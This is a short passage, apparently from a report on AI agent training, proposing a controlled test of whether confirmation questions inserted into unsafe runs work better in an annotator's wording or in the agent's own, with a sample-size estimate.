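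A fair test would vary only the wording and keep the states and the decision fixed. The developer would take the same unsafe runs and insert the confirmation question at the same points, once in the annotator's words and once in the agent's own. A reviewer would check that the permission requested is the same in both versions. The developer would then train one copy of the agent on each set, using the same loss, and count how often each copy asks for confirmation on new tasks. Telling a rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 350 test runs per agent at the usual statistical standards, plus repeated training runs to measure how much the rate varies by chance. None of the studies described here makes this comparison with safety edits.
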